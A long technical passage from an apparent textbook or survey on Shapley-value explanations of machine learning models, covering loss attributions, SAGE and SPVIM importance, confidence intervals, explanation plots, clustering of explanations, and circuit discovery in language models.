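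The same reasoning applies to a loss. The table gives the squared errors for two possible lengths of the 70-year-old's operation.

| Actual length | Squared error at age 40 | At age 70 | At age 75 | Loss attribution of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 900 | 100 | 0 | −800 |
| 105 minutes | 2,025 | 25 | 225 | −2,000 |

Age gets a negative loss attribution in both cases, but entering an age of 75 would reduce the error in the first case and increase it in the second.

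The theorems do not make attributions wrong as comparisons with a baseline, but they matter for the most natural use of a loss attribution, which is judging whether correcting a suspicious input would reduce the error. Anyone with access to the model can test this directly by entering the corrected value and running the model again. Loss attributions can then help decide which inputs to check first.

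### Features that do not affect the result

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley explanations on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They construct small classifiers in which irrelevant features get nonzero Shapley values, and others in which relevant features get zero.

To see the first problem, suppose a model outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$ or $x_2 = 0$, and 0 otherwise. Each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the example to explain is $(1, 1)$. Here $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. The table shows the results for a label of 1.

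| Known features | Average prediction | Squared error of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 1/16 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The prediction attribution of $x_2$ is −1/8, the average of −1/4 when $x_2$ comes first and 0 when it comes second. Its loss attribution is +3/32, which suggests that $x_2$ made the prediction worse, although the prediction is perfect and $x_2$ could not have changed it.

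The objection therefore also applies to losses. Defenders can reply that Shapley values measure how much learning a feature changes the expected result, averaged over what else is known. If $x_1$ is unknown, learning that $x_2 = 1$ does make an output of 1 less likely. That is a reasonable defense of the definition, but it does not help an analyst who takes every nonzero attribution as a sign that the feature affected the outcome. Here too, rerunning the model with $x_1$ kept at 1 shows that changing $x_2$ leaves the loss at 0.

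## Averaging loss attributions into a measure of feature importance

A useful feature can raise the loss on many individual examples. In the earlier model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, suppose the labels equal $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise. Suppose also that the features and the noise are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. No model could predict these labels better, yet $x_1$ has a positive loss attribution on about 37% of examples. Averaging over many examples removes the effect of the noise and combines the local explanations into a global one.

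### SAGE values

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, starts from a game about the whole dataset. The value of a set of features is the reduction in expected loss from knowing them:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big].$$

Here $f_S(x_S)$ is the average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction when none are, and the expectations run over examples and their labels. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value in this game.

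For a single example $(x, y)$, the loss game is $L_{x,y}(S) = \ell(f_S(x_S), y)$. The SAGE game equals a constant minus the average of these games. The constant cancels out of every marginal contribution, so linearity gives

$$\phi_i(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_i(L_{X,Y})\big].$$

A SAGE value is therefore the average loss attribution with the sign reversed. In the example above, the loss attributions of $x_1$ average −1, so its SAGE value is 1. The SAGE value of $x_2$ is also 1, and together they account for the fall in expected squared error from 3 to 1. The loss attributions of $x_1$ have a standard deviation of about 2.6, so their average has a standard error of about 0.26 over 100 examples and 0.026 over 10,000.

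Analysts more often average prediction attributions than loss attributions. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes the mean absolute attribution and the mean squared attribution as the two most common ways to turn SHAP values into a global measure. Both measure how far a feature typically moves the prediction. Neither uses the labels, so shuffling the labels would leave both unchanged, even though the features would then be useless for predicting them. A SAGE value instead measures whether the model's use of a feature improves its predictions.

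### When a feature starts to hurt

A linear model shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose the model's prediction rises by $\beta$ for each unit of a feature $X$, while the label rises by $b$. $X$ has variance $V$, is independent of the other features and the noise, and has the same mean and variance in the background data as in the examples.

When $X$ is missing, the average prediction uses its mean $\mu$, so the error contains the whole effect $b(X - \mu)$. Once $X$ is known, the error contains only $(b - \beta)(X - \mu)$. The rest of the error is independent of $X$, so it does not affect the difference in expected squared error:

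$$b^2V - (b-\beta)^2V = \beta V(2b - \beta).$$

The reduction is the same in every order of arrival, so it is the SAGE value for the loss of the average prediction.

The average of the losses also counts the variance from filling in the missing feature at random, which adds $\beta^2V$ to the loss before $X$ is known. The reduction becomes

$$b^2V + \beta^2V - (b-\beta)^2V = 2\beta bV.$$

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, gives the same number here because shuffling a feature replaces its values with random draws unrelated to the label, and the average of the losses fills in a missing feature the same way.

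The table uses a fitted slope of 2 and a variance of 1.

| Actual slope | SAGE value, loss of the average prediction | Average of the losses, or permutation importance | Mean squared prediction attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| −0.5 | −6 | −2 | 4 |

When importance is measured with the loss of the average prediction, the feature counts as harmful once the actual slope falls below half the fitted slope, because ignoring the feature (a slope of 0) is then closer to the truth than using the fitted slope. With the average of the losses, it counts as harmful only once the actual slope changes sign. Suppose the hospital model adds two minutes per year of age, but each year now adds only half a minute. The forecasts would improve if the model treated every patient as having the average age. Permutation importance, which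 averages the losses, stays positive because shuffling ages among patients would make the forecasts even worse.

The loss of the average prediction therefore better indicates whether a model overuses a feature. However, a negative value does not mean the feature should be left out of the next model. After retraining, the slope would be 0.5 and the SAGE value $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so the feature would reduce the loss again.

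The first row, where the slopes agree, is a case of a more general result. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider an ideal model under squared error, with one feature missing and its values drawn from their distribution given the other features. They prove that taking the loss for each draw gives exactly twice the importance that taking the loss of the average prediction gives, even if the model is nonlinear and the features are correlated. Averaging the predictions from $n$ draws before taking the loss overstates the importance by a factor of $1 + 1/n$. For an ideal model, the choice therefore changes the scale of the scores but not their ranking. This does not hold for a model whose slopes are wrong, as the other rows show.

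Sarpong and Commey define SAGE's game by computing the loss for each filled-in example and then averaging, whereas Covert and colleagues average the predictions before computing the loss. Averaging the loss attributions from SHAP's tree software is also a version of averaging the losses, so it can miss a feature that the model overuses.

### The ideal model and mutual information

As noted earlier, the SAGE values of the best possible classifier measure information. Covert and colleagues derive this for log loss and conditional averaging as follows:

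1. The ideal classifier outputs the true probability of each label given all the features. Averaging over the missing features given the known ones turns this into the true probability given the known features alone.
2. The expected log loss of those probabilities is the entropy $H(Y \mid X_S)$, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the label. The value of a set of features is therefore $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S)$. This is the mutual information $I(Y; X_S)$, the amount that the features reveal about the label.
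3. Adding feature $i$ to the set $S$ raises the value by $I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$, the extra information from $X_i$ when $X_S$ is already known.

The SAGE value is the Shapley-weighted average of these amounts:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\; I(Y; X_i \mid X_S).$$

No term can be negative, because on average extra knowledge never increases uncertainty.

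For example, suppose an operation starts late when, and only when, the previous one overran and a nurse is absent. The two conditions are independent, and each holds half the time. Before either condition is known, the uncertainty about a late start, measured as expected log loss, is 0.562.

| Measure | Each condition | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Information when nothing else is known | 0.216 | 0.432 |
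| Information when the other condition is known | 0.347 | 0.693 |
| SAGE value | 0.281 | 0.562 |

Covert and colleagues sort other importance measures similarly. Training a model on each feature alone corresponds to the first row, and here it leaves some information unassigned. Retraining without each feature in turn corresponds to the second row and counts some information twice.

The result also helps to interpret negative SAGE values, which can come from sampling error, from the unrealistic inputs that marginal averaging creates when features are correlated, or from a model that is not ideal for the data. With independent features and enough sampling, only a non-ideal model can explain a negative value. The table of slopes shows such a case for squared error, where reductions in variance take the place of information.

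### Estimating SAGE values by sampling

Covert and colleagues estimate SAGE values without computing any complete local explanation. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. It computes the average prediction over the dataset.
2. It draws a labelled example and a random order of the features, and computes the loss of the average prediction for that label.
3. It reveals the example's features in that order. After each one, it fills in the missing features many times, averages the predictions and computes the new loss. The feature just revealed gets credit for the fall in loss.
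4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and averages each feature's credits.

The experiments used marginal averaging to fill in missing features, with 512 background examples for most datasets. With 12 features, one pass through them takes 12 × 512 = 6,144 model evaluations.

The variance of the estimates falls in proportion to the number of passes $n$. If the credits for feature $i$ have standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the algorithm stops when

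$$\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}} < t\,\big(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\big),$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the current estimate and $t$ is a tolerance such as 0.01. In other words, the largest standard error must be below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Features whose scores are closer together than that may still be in the wrong order. The test also cannot detect error from the choice of background examples, since every pass uses the same ones.

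The algorithm is efficient because it doesn't need an accurate explanation of any single example. In the case that opened this section, using one random order for each of 10,000 examples estimates the SAGE value of $x_1$ with a standard error of 0.028. Exact loss attributions for the same examples would reduce it only to 0.026. Most of the variation comes from differences between examples, which sampling more orders per example cannot remove.

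When Covert and colleagues computed the same values by averaging local explanations, they needed 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations, a factor roughly equal to the number of examples in the dataset. They required every local explanation to meet the 1% tolerance, and they acknowledge that a looser requirement would narrow the gap. Avoiding these extra evaluations matters only to someone who wants only the global scores, because an analyst who already has loss attributions for every operation can average them without evaluating the model again.

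### Comparing the scores with retrained models

To test whether SAGE values reflect predictive power, Covert and colleagues used five datasets: bank marketing, bicycle rentals, credit quality, breast cancer subtypes and MNIST (images of handwritten digits). They drew thousands of random subsets of features, trained a new model on each, and measured how closely the models' performance correlated with the total SAGE value of the features in the subset. The table shows the correlations.

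| Dataset | Features | SAGE | Permutation importance | Models with one feature | Retraining without each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Bicycle rentals | 12 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Credit quality | 20 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.45 |

SAGE came first on three datasets and second on the other two, but its lead over permutation importance was never more than 0.003. The clearest result is that retraining without each feature fails when there are many features. Removing one pixel from an image hardly affects a retrained model, so the scores are mostly noise.

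The high correlations are less impressive than they look because the subsets ranged in size from very small to nearly complete, and larger subsets usually allow better predictions. Giving every feature the same positive score might therefore also produce a high correlation, but the comparison does not include that baseline.

A second experiment on MNIST separates the methods more clearly. The researchers trained new models on only the pixels each method ranked highest, then on only those it ranked lowest. SAGE was best at finding pixels that gave high accuracy. Models trained on one pixel at a time were best at finding useless pixels, though SAGE also did well at this and most of the other methods failed. This is better evidence for SAGE, but it comes from a single dataset, and the comparison was with other importance scores, not with methods designed to choose a set of features that work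 well together.

Existing knowledge about breast cancer genes offers some support for the SAGE results. The researchers picked some of the model's 50 genes for their known links to the disease and the rest at random. The known genes received the highest SAGE values. The researchers also point out that the top-ranked gene among the random ones has a documented link to lung cancer, but with so many genes under study, such a link is easy to find afterwards.

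All these experiments used models that worked well. Covert and colleagues also tested SAGE on deliberately corrupted features, which is closer to its use in monitoring.

### Importance in the population

A SAGE value describes one trained model. A scientist may instead want to know how useful a measurement is for predicting an outcome, regardless of the model. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM) for this purpose. In its game, the value of a set of features is the performance of the best possible model that uses only those features, as measured by explained variance, classification accuracy or another standard metric.

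This game matches SAGE with conditional averaging under squared error or log loss when the model is ideal, but the two can differ greatly when the model is flawed. In the slope example with a fitted slope of 2 and an actual slope of 0.5, the SAGE value is −2, but SPVIM based on squared error is 0.25 because the best model would use the correct slope. SPVIM is never negative, so it cannot show that a model is misusing a feature.

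Estimating SPVIM requires training a model on each subset of the features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. The Shapley values are the solution to a weighted regression over these subsets, so Williamson and Feng sample subsets in proportion to their weights, train a model on each, and fit the regression to the results. They prove that the number of sampled subsets only needs to grow in proportion to the number of observations, $n$. With about $n$ subsets, the sampling error is similar in size to the error from limited data, which more computing can't reduce. Many draws are repeats because the weights favor very small and very large subsets.

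They also prove that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, which gives confidence intervals. When a feature has zero importance, the usual variance estimate shrinks too far as the number of subsets grows, which would produce too many false positives. Their test avoids this by estimating the two quantities it compares on separate parts of the data.

In simulations with 200 features, three of which directly affected the outcome, the coverage of the 95% intervals approached 95% as the sample grew from 500 to 4,000. The test nearly always detected these three features. It often missed four others that were only correlated with them and whose true importance was small or close to zero.

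Williamson and Feng then applied SPVIM to 4,000 intensive care records with 37 features, to find which measurements help predict death in hospital. They ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. Each run needed models for only 119 distinct feature subsets and took two hours. The two SPVIM rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.37 for rankings by mean absolute SHAP values and 0.39 for rankings by a measure based on LIME. A score of patients' consciousness ranked first with both kinds of model, as doctors would expect, but the confidence intervals were wide.

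The researchers conclude that mean absolute SHAP values are a poor substitute for SPVIM. That is fair if the goal is to learn about patients. But the SHAP values may still describe the models accurately, since two models can predict equally well while relying on different features.

### Confidence intervals and tests

The error bars from the SAGE algorithm measure only how close the estimates are to the values for the dataset used, not how much the scores would change with new data. The algorithm can draw the same example many times, so with enough passes its error bars shrink toward zero even on a dataset of 100 examples.

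Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) present *xplainfi*, an R package that computes many importance measures, including SAGE with marginal or conditional averaging. They distinguish three things an importance score can describe, each of which needs its own kind of interval: one trained model, a learning method that would produce a different model from each new sample, and the true relationship in the population.

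If the model and the background data are fixed and the loss attributions are exact, a SAGE value is an ordinary average over examples, so the usual standard error of a mean applies. This standard error is too small if the examples are not independent, as when they are surgical operations and one surgeon performed many of them.

For a learning method, xplainfi trains models on repeated random splits of the data and compares their scores. The splits share training examples, so a naive confidence interval is much too narrow. The package offers a correction that widens the interval, but Burk and colleagues describe the result as better, though still imperfect. The correction has been evaluated mainly for permutation importance, and they consider its use with other measures experimental. They exclude SAGE's own error bars as a method of inference because nobody has established how often such intervals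 contain the true value.

They simulate an outcome equal to $2x_1 + x_3$ plus a little noise. A third feature, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own, and $x_4$ is pure noise. With boosted trees, the corrected interval for the permutation importance of $x_2$ lies just above zero. That can be right if the target is the learning method, which makes slight use of $x_2$, but it would be a false discovery if the target is the population. A test that retrains a random forest without each feature gives even $x_4$ a $p$-value of about $10^{-33}$, although removing $x_4$ made the forest worse by only 0.004, compared with 0.75 for $x_1$. With thousands of examples, a tiny $p$-value can accompany a negligible effect, so the size of a score matters as much as its significance.

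Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for whether a feature's permutation importance is zero in the population. An ordinary t-test produces too many false positives, especially when features are strongly correlated.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, proposes intervals for a measure similar to SAGE that uses conditional averaging. One obstacle is that averaging predictions over a limited number of draws for the missing features makes the squared error too high. Gnasso splits the draws into two independent halves, computes the error of each half's average prediction, and multiplies the two errors instead of squaring one. The random parts of the two errors are independent, so the product is correct on average.

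In simulations with 500 examples and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other, and larger samples did not fix the problem. Gnasso recommends scoring such features as a group or estimating the variance by resampling the data. Coverage also fell to 80% and 88% when the method assumed the wrong kind of dependence between two features.

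Gnasso's measure compares the average prediction with the full model's prediction, not with the label. For a linear model with independent features, it equals $\beta^2V$ whatever the actual slope is. It is 4 in every row of the earlier table of slopes and is never negative. The intervals therefore show how certain one can be that a feature carries information about the model's output, but not whether the feature improves the predictions.

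Whitehouse and colleagues fill a similar gap for the mean absolute and mean squared prediction attributions, for which they found no earlier method of computing confidence intervals. The absolute value is harder to handle because its graph has a sharp corner at zero, where the standard theory fails, so they replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows. Their intervals concern the true relationship between the features and the average outcome, and they use a trained model only to estimate that relationship. A hospital that wants to know whether a feature is harming its current model would still need that model's loss attributions.

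## Combining explanations of many predictions to describe a model's behaviour

A single importance score mixes two things: how large a feature's effect is and how many examples it affects. Suppose the hospital model adds 100 minutes to its forecast for the 2% of operations with a rare complication, and 7.84 minutes for the half that use a certain machine. Suppose also that neither feature interacts with any other. Marginal averaging compares each forecast with the average one, which gives these attributions in minutes:

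| Feature | Attribution if present | Attribution if absent | Mean absolute attribution | Mean squared attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complication | +98 | −2 | 3.92 | 196 |
| Machine | +3.92 | −3.92 | 3.92 | 15.4 |

The first average makes the features look equally important, and the second makes the complication look far more important. Neither shows that one feature matters a lot for a few patients while the other matters a little for everyone. A SAGE value is also an average, so it has the same weakness.

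A single number per feature can be enough to rank features by importance. Lundberg and colleagues found that the mean absolute attribution identified the features that truly mattered better than permutation importance or the usual score built into tree software. Describing how a model uses a feature, though, requires keeping the individual attributions and plotting or grouping them.

### Summary plots

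A summary plot shows the prediction attributions of every feature on every example. Each feature has a row with one dot per example. The dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its color shows whether the feature's value is high or low. Dots with similar attributions pile up, so a reader can see how large the effects are, how common they are and which feature values cause them.

Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot for a model of mortality in the United States. The data came from a health survey that examined people between 1971 and 1974 and followed them until 1992. The dataset has 79 features for 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom had a recorded death by 1992. The model's output is the logarithm of a relative death rate, so adding 0.7 to it roughly doubles the rate.

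Age had by far the largest effects, followed by sex. Being a man rather than a woman added about 0.6, as much as seven extra years of age. Blood protein ranked low by average attribution, but for a few people with high values it was among the most important features. Many other medical measurements also had large effects for only a few people.

A feature that matters to only a few people always has a long tail on one side, as the complication does in the table. In the mortality plot, all the tails point toward higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues take this to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early but few ways to live unusually long.

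The rows rank features by the average size of their effects, so a feature with rare, large effects can sit near the bottom or be left out of a plot that shows only the top few rows. The order also depends on the background data, as in the earlier case of the 74-year-old man. Chen and colleagues repeated that comparison for many men aged 62 to 75. Hiding features in the order obtained by comparing these men with other older men changed the model's output more than using the order obtained with the general population. But the test hid a feature by replacing its value with the older men's average, which favors attributions that use older men for comparison.

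### Dependence plots

A dependence plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis, its attribution on the vertical axis, and one dot per example. If a model only adds up separate contributions from its features, marginal averaging gives examples with the same feature value the same attribution, so the dots form a single curve. If dots at the same value spread vertically, the feature's attribution also depends on the other features.

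In the mortality model, the attribution for systolic blood pressure starts to rise between 120 and 140 mmHg, which agrees with earlier medical research. Among people with a reading of 180 mmHg, the attribution ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, so the same reading multiplies the predicted death rate by about 1.2 for some people and 1.8 for others. Coloring the dots by age shows that age accounts for most of this spread, with the model adding more risk for high blood pressure in younger people. A partial dependence plot, the traditional alternative, would hide this difference because it shows only the average prediction at each blood pressure.

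Lundberg and colleagues also modeled which patients with chronic kidney disease would reach its final stage within four years. In this model, the attribution for blood pressure starts to rise at about 125 mmHg. Part of the variation in this attribution among patients with the same blood pressure is associated with blood urea nitrogen, a waste product the kidneys normally remove.

If the attributions use conditional averaging, correlation between features can cause vertical spread even when the model has no interactions. In the earlier example with $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and a correlation of 0.5, the attribution of $x_1 = 1$ is 1.75 when $x_2 = -2$ but 0.75 when $x_2 = 2$, although the model only adds its features.

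The same kind of plot works for loss attributions. In the hospital model, the time of day lowers the loss most just after 7:30 and 8:30 in the morning. The hospitals schedule long elective operations at those times, so the model has apparently learned to recognize them by the time of day. Spread in a loss plot is even weaker evidence of interactions in the model, because the loss attribution also depends on the label, which can differ between operations that start at the same time.

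### Interaction values

SHAP interaction values separate a feature's own effect from the effects it has jointly with others. Their input is the same game $v$ as before, and their output for each example is a table with a row and a column for every feature. For two features $i$ and $j$, the calculation starts with how much more $i$ adds when $j$ is known:

$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

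The interaction value is a weighted average of this quantity over the subsets of the other features, divided equally between the two:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\, \nabla_{ij}(S).$$

What remains of the feature's attribution is its main effect:

$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}.$$

All the entries together add up to the prediction minus the base value.

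For example, the earlier tree for heart surgery forecast 80 minutes with neither feature known, 140 with only the procedure, 80 with only the patient's age and 200 with both. The attributions were +90 for the procedure and +30 for age. Here $\nabla = 200 - 140 - 80 + 80 = 60$, so each feature's share of the interaction is 30.

| Feature | Main effect | Share of the interaction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
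| Procedure | +60 | +30 | +90 |
| Age | 0 | +30 | +30 |

Age matters in this comparison only because the operation is heart surgery, and the attribution of +30 alone does not show this dependence.

For tree models, Tree SHAP speeds up the calculation. It computes the attribution of feature $i$ twice, once with feature $j$ always known and once with $j$ always missing, and takes half the difference. Repeating this for every feature $j$ multiplies the running time by the number of features.

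For the mortality model, the method splits the blood pressure plot into one plot of the interaction with age and another of everything else. Adding their heights restores the original plot. The interaction values for sex and age show that the gap in predicted risk between men and women is widest at about 60. The ordinary attributions hide this pattern because being male raises the predicted risk at every age. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that deaths from heart disease among men near 60 could explain the wider gap.

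In the kidney model, a high white blood cell count raises the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen is also high. White blood cells are a common marker of inflammation, so the finding fits a theory that inflammation speeds up kidney damage. This is a reason to investigate the theory further, but the finding does not test it.

Interaction values, like attributions, depend on how one fills in missing features. In the additive example with correlated features, conditional averaging gives each feature an interaction value of +0.25 for the input $(1, -2)$, though the model has no interactions. Tree SHAP estimates the conditional average, so it can have the same problem. Part of the interaction between age and blood pressure shown in the mortality plots might therefore arise because blood pressure tends to rise with age.

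Squared error makes features interact even when the model only adds them. In the running example, the loss attribution of −3 is a main effect of −1 plus an interaction value of −2, and the attribution of +6 is a main effect of +8 plus an interaction value of −2.

### Grouping examples by their explanations

Ordinary clustering groups examples with similar feature values. The groups depend on the units, since recording age in days instead of years makes differences in age seem much larger. Clustering also weights irrelevant features as heavily as relevant ones, so it would sort patients into the same groups for a study of kidney disease as for a study of diabetes.

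Clustering by explanation groups examples by their attributions instead of their feature values. The attributions all have the same unit as the model's output, such as minutes or log-odds, and a feature that barely affects the output has little effect on the groups. Examples are grouped together when the model gives them similar predictions for similar reasons.

Lundberg and colleagues clustered the people in the mortality study this way. The broad groups followed age and contained smaller ones, such as people with high blood pressure early in life, young people with signs of inflammation, and underweight older people. Doctors already knew that these groups were at high risk, which makes the clusters believable but also means a reader looking for familiar groups could easily find some.

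Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the attributions vary most. In the kidney data, the first direction followed creatinine in the blood, a sign of how well the kidneys filter. The second followed protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage. The two measurements identified different patients, which supports the medical advice to test for both. The same analysis of the raw feature values was much harder to interpret.

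Two studies with simulated data tested whether the method finds groups known to exist. In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025), the attributions of a boosted-tree model formed four clear clusters, a finer division than the classes the model was trained to predict. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on data in which one class had two hidden subgroups. The attributions of all three separated the subgroups, most cleanly for a neural network. This suggests the groups do not depend entirely on the choice of model, although simulated groups are probably easier to find than real ones.

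### Grouping errors by cause

Clustering loss attributions instead of prediction attributions should group a model's errors by cause. For example, three forecasts might have equally large errors, with the operating room raising the loss in two and the procedure raising it in the third. Their loss attributions would separate the third from the other two, but sorting by error size would not.

*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* describes an experiment of this kind, in which the label has its own attribution alongside the features. The experiment clustered these explanations with k-means and predicted each example's squared error from the average squared error in its cluster. With only a few clusters, these predictions explained a large share of the variation in error. Explanations from LIME needed many more clusters to explain as much, and clusters of the raw data did worst.

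The result follows partly from the definition of Shapley values. They add up to the loss minus a constant, so examples with nearly the same attributions must have nearly the same loss. The experiment did not test whether the errors in a cluster came from the same fault, such as a wrongly recorded feature, which someone repairing a model would need to know.

Random variation in the labels also makes the task harder. In the running example, the same input gets loss attributions of −3 and +6 if the label is 1, but +1 and −2 if the label is −1. Distance-based clustering would put these two cases far apart, even though the input is the same. Comparing only the proportions between the attributions would remove differences in size. The signs would still be opposite, but that can be useful if it separates forecasts that were too low from those that were too high.

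*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), like Data Shapley, traces errors to training examples instead of features. It groups test examples by how the training examples influence the model's loss on them. For each group on which the model performs poorly, it lists the training examples that raised the loss most.

### Choosing a few explanations to read

Another approach is to select a small number of local explanations for a person to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed one way to do this when they introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Their method, submodular pick, begins with a table $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of example $i$. For text, a feature's overall importance is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. The value of a set of examples $V$ is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least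 one of their explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,\big]\; I_j .$$

The algorithm repeatedly adds the example that raises this total most. A second example with the same features adds nothing, so the selection stays varied. Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large datasets, but the algorithm always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

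"Why Should I Trust You?" tested submodular pick on two classifiers that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was 94.0% accurate on test messages but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on details such as message headers. The second, trained without many of those details, was 88.6% accurate on the test messages and 69.0% on the web pages. People without expertise in machine learning read explanations from both and guessed which would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and they did much better with examples from submodular pick than with random ones. If they had gone by accuracy on the test messages alone, they would have chosen the wrong classifier. Unlike a summary plot, however, a handful of chosen explanations can't show how common each pattern is.

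Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, reduce many local explanations to a few that can stand in for the whole model. Each explanation must itself be a simple model that can make predictions for other examples. The method has three steps:

1. It generates a large number of these simple models, by default 500.
2. It measures how closely each one matches the original model on every example.
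3. It selects a few that together match the original as closely as possible on as many examples as possible, again by adding the best one at a time.

On twelve datasets, about five of the simple models usually matched the original model on new data nearly as well as all 500, and sometimes better. The method also matched or beat submodular pick on the census dataset the researchers highlight. On that dataset, however, a single linear model was closer on average to the original on new examples than the full set of local explanations was. The linear model was accurate enough for only about 60% of those examples. A set of local explanations is therefore worth comparing with one simple model before anyone relies on it.

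### Finding irrelevant cues in image classifiers

For an image, attributions form a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the prediction. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, clustered heatmaps to find the different ways a classifier recognizes the same kind of object. They made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the model and divides it among the pixels. They then shrank the heatmaps to the same small size and applied spectral clustering, which groups items using a network of their similarities. This method produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and large gaps in the list indicated well-separated groups for a person to inspect.

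One classifier appeared to have four ways of recognizing horses in a collection of 9,963 photographs. It relied on a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a photographer's tag in upright pictures, or a tag in wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. Adding a tag to a picture of a car changed the prediction from "car" to "horse", and cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the classifier much less confident. These tests are strong evidence that the tag drove the predictions.

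The method also revealed a fault that people had missed when looking through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object. A neural network recognized airplanes partly by the borders that software had added to make the pictures square. In airplane pictures, these borders were usually plain blue sky.

The tag was fairly easy to find, since it was common and sat near the edge of the picture, but it still produced two clusters because its position depended on the picture's shape. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested the method under harder conditions, with little data and very few examples that broke the misleading pattern. They used the clusters to label groups of images for methods that correct a faulty classifier, and compared the results with those from true labels. The clustering worked poorly when the features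 were complex or one group was very small, which is a problem for safety checks because the rare cases are often the important ones.

### Language models

Averaging causes the same problem in recent work on language models. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a model's network that is enough to reproduce its behavior on some task. They score how much each connection contributes on every example, average the scores over the examples, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this assumes the model handles every example the same way.

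The first experiment mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and tested circuits from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. A score of 1 means a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior, and 0 means it does no better than a baseline with the whole circuit disabled.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
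| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture does well on both tasks, so one can't tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. 98% of its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits.

The researchers then compared different versions of the same task, such as sentences in the active and passive voice, across four tasks and three models. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. These 7 are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, because when only one circuit works on the other version, it may simply contain the other circuit. To keep such mechanisms apart, Rai and colleagues cluster the examples by their scores before averaging, then find a circuit for each cluster. They treat the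 clusters as hypotheses to test, not as proof of distinct mechanisms.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups a language model's internal units instead of its examples. For each prompt, it measures which words activate a unit and which possible next words the unit makes more or less likely. Two units count as similar only if they agree on both. On questions such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, almost no pairs of units within the method's 64 groups had completely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs for k-means. The groups were still not sharply separate, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The method also located groups of units responsible for a trick that made Llama 3.1 give harmful medical advice.

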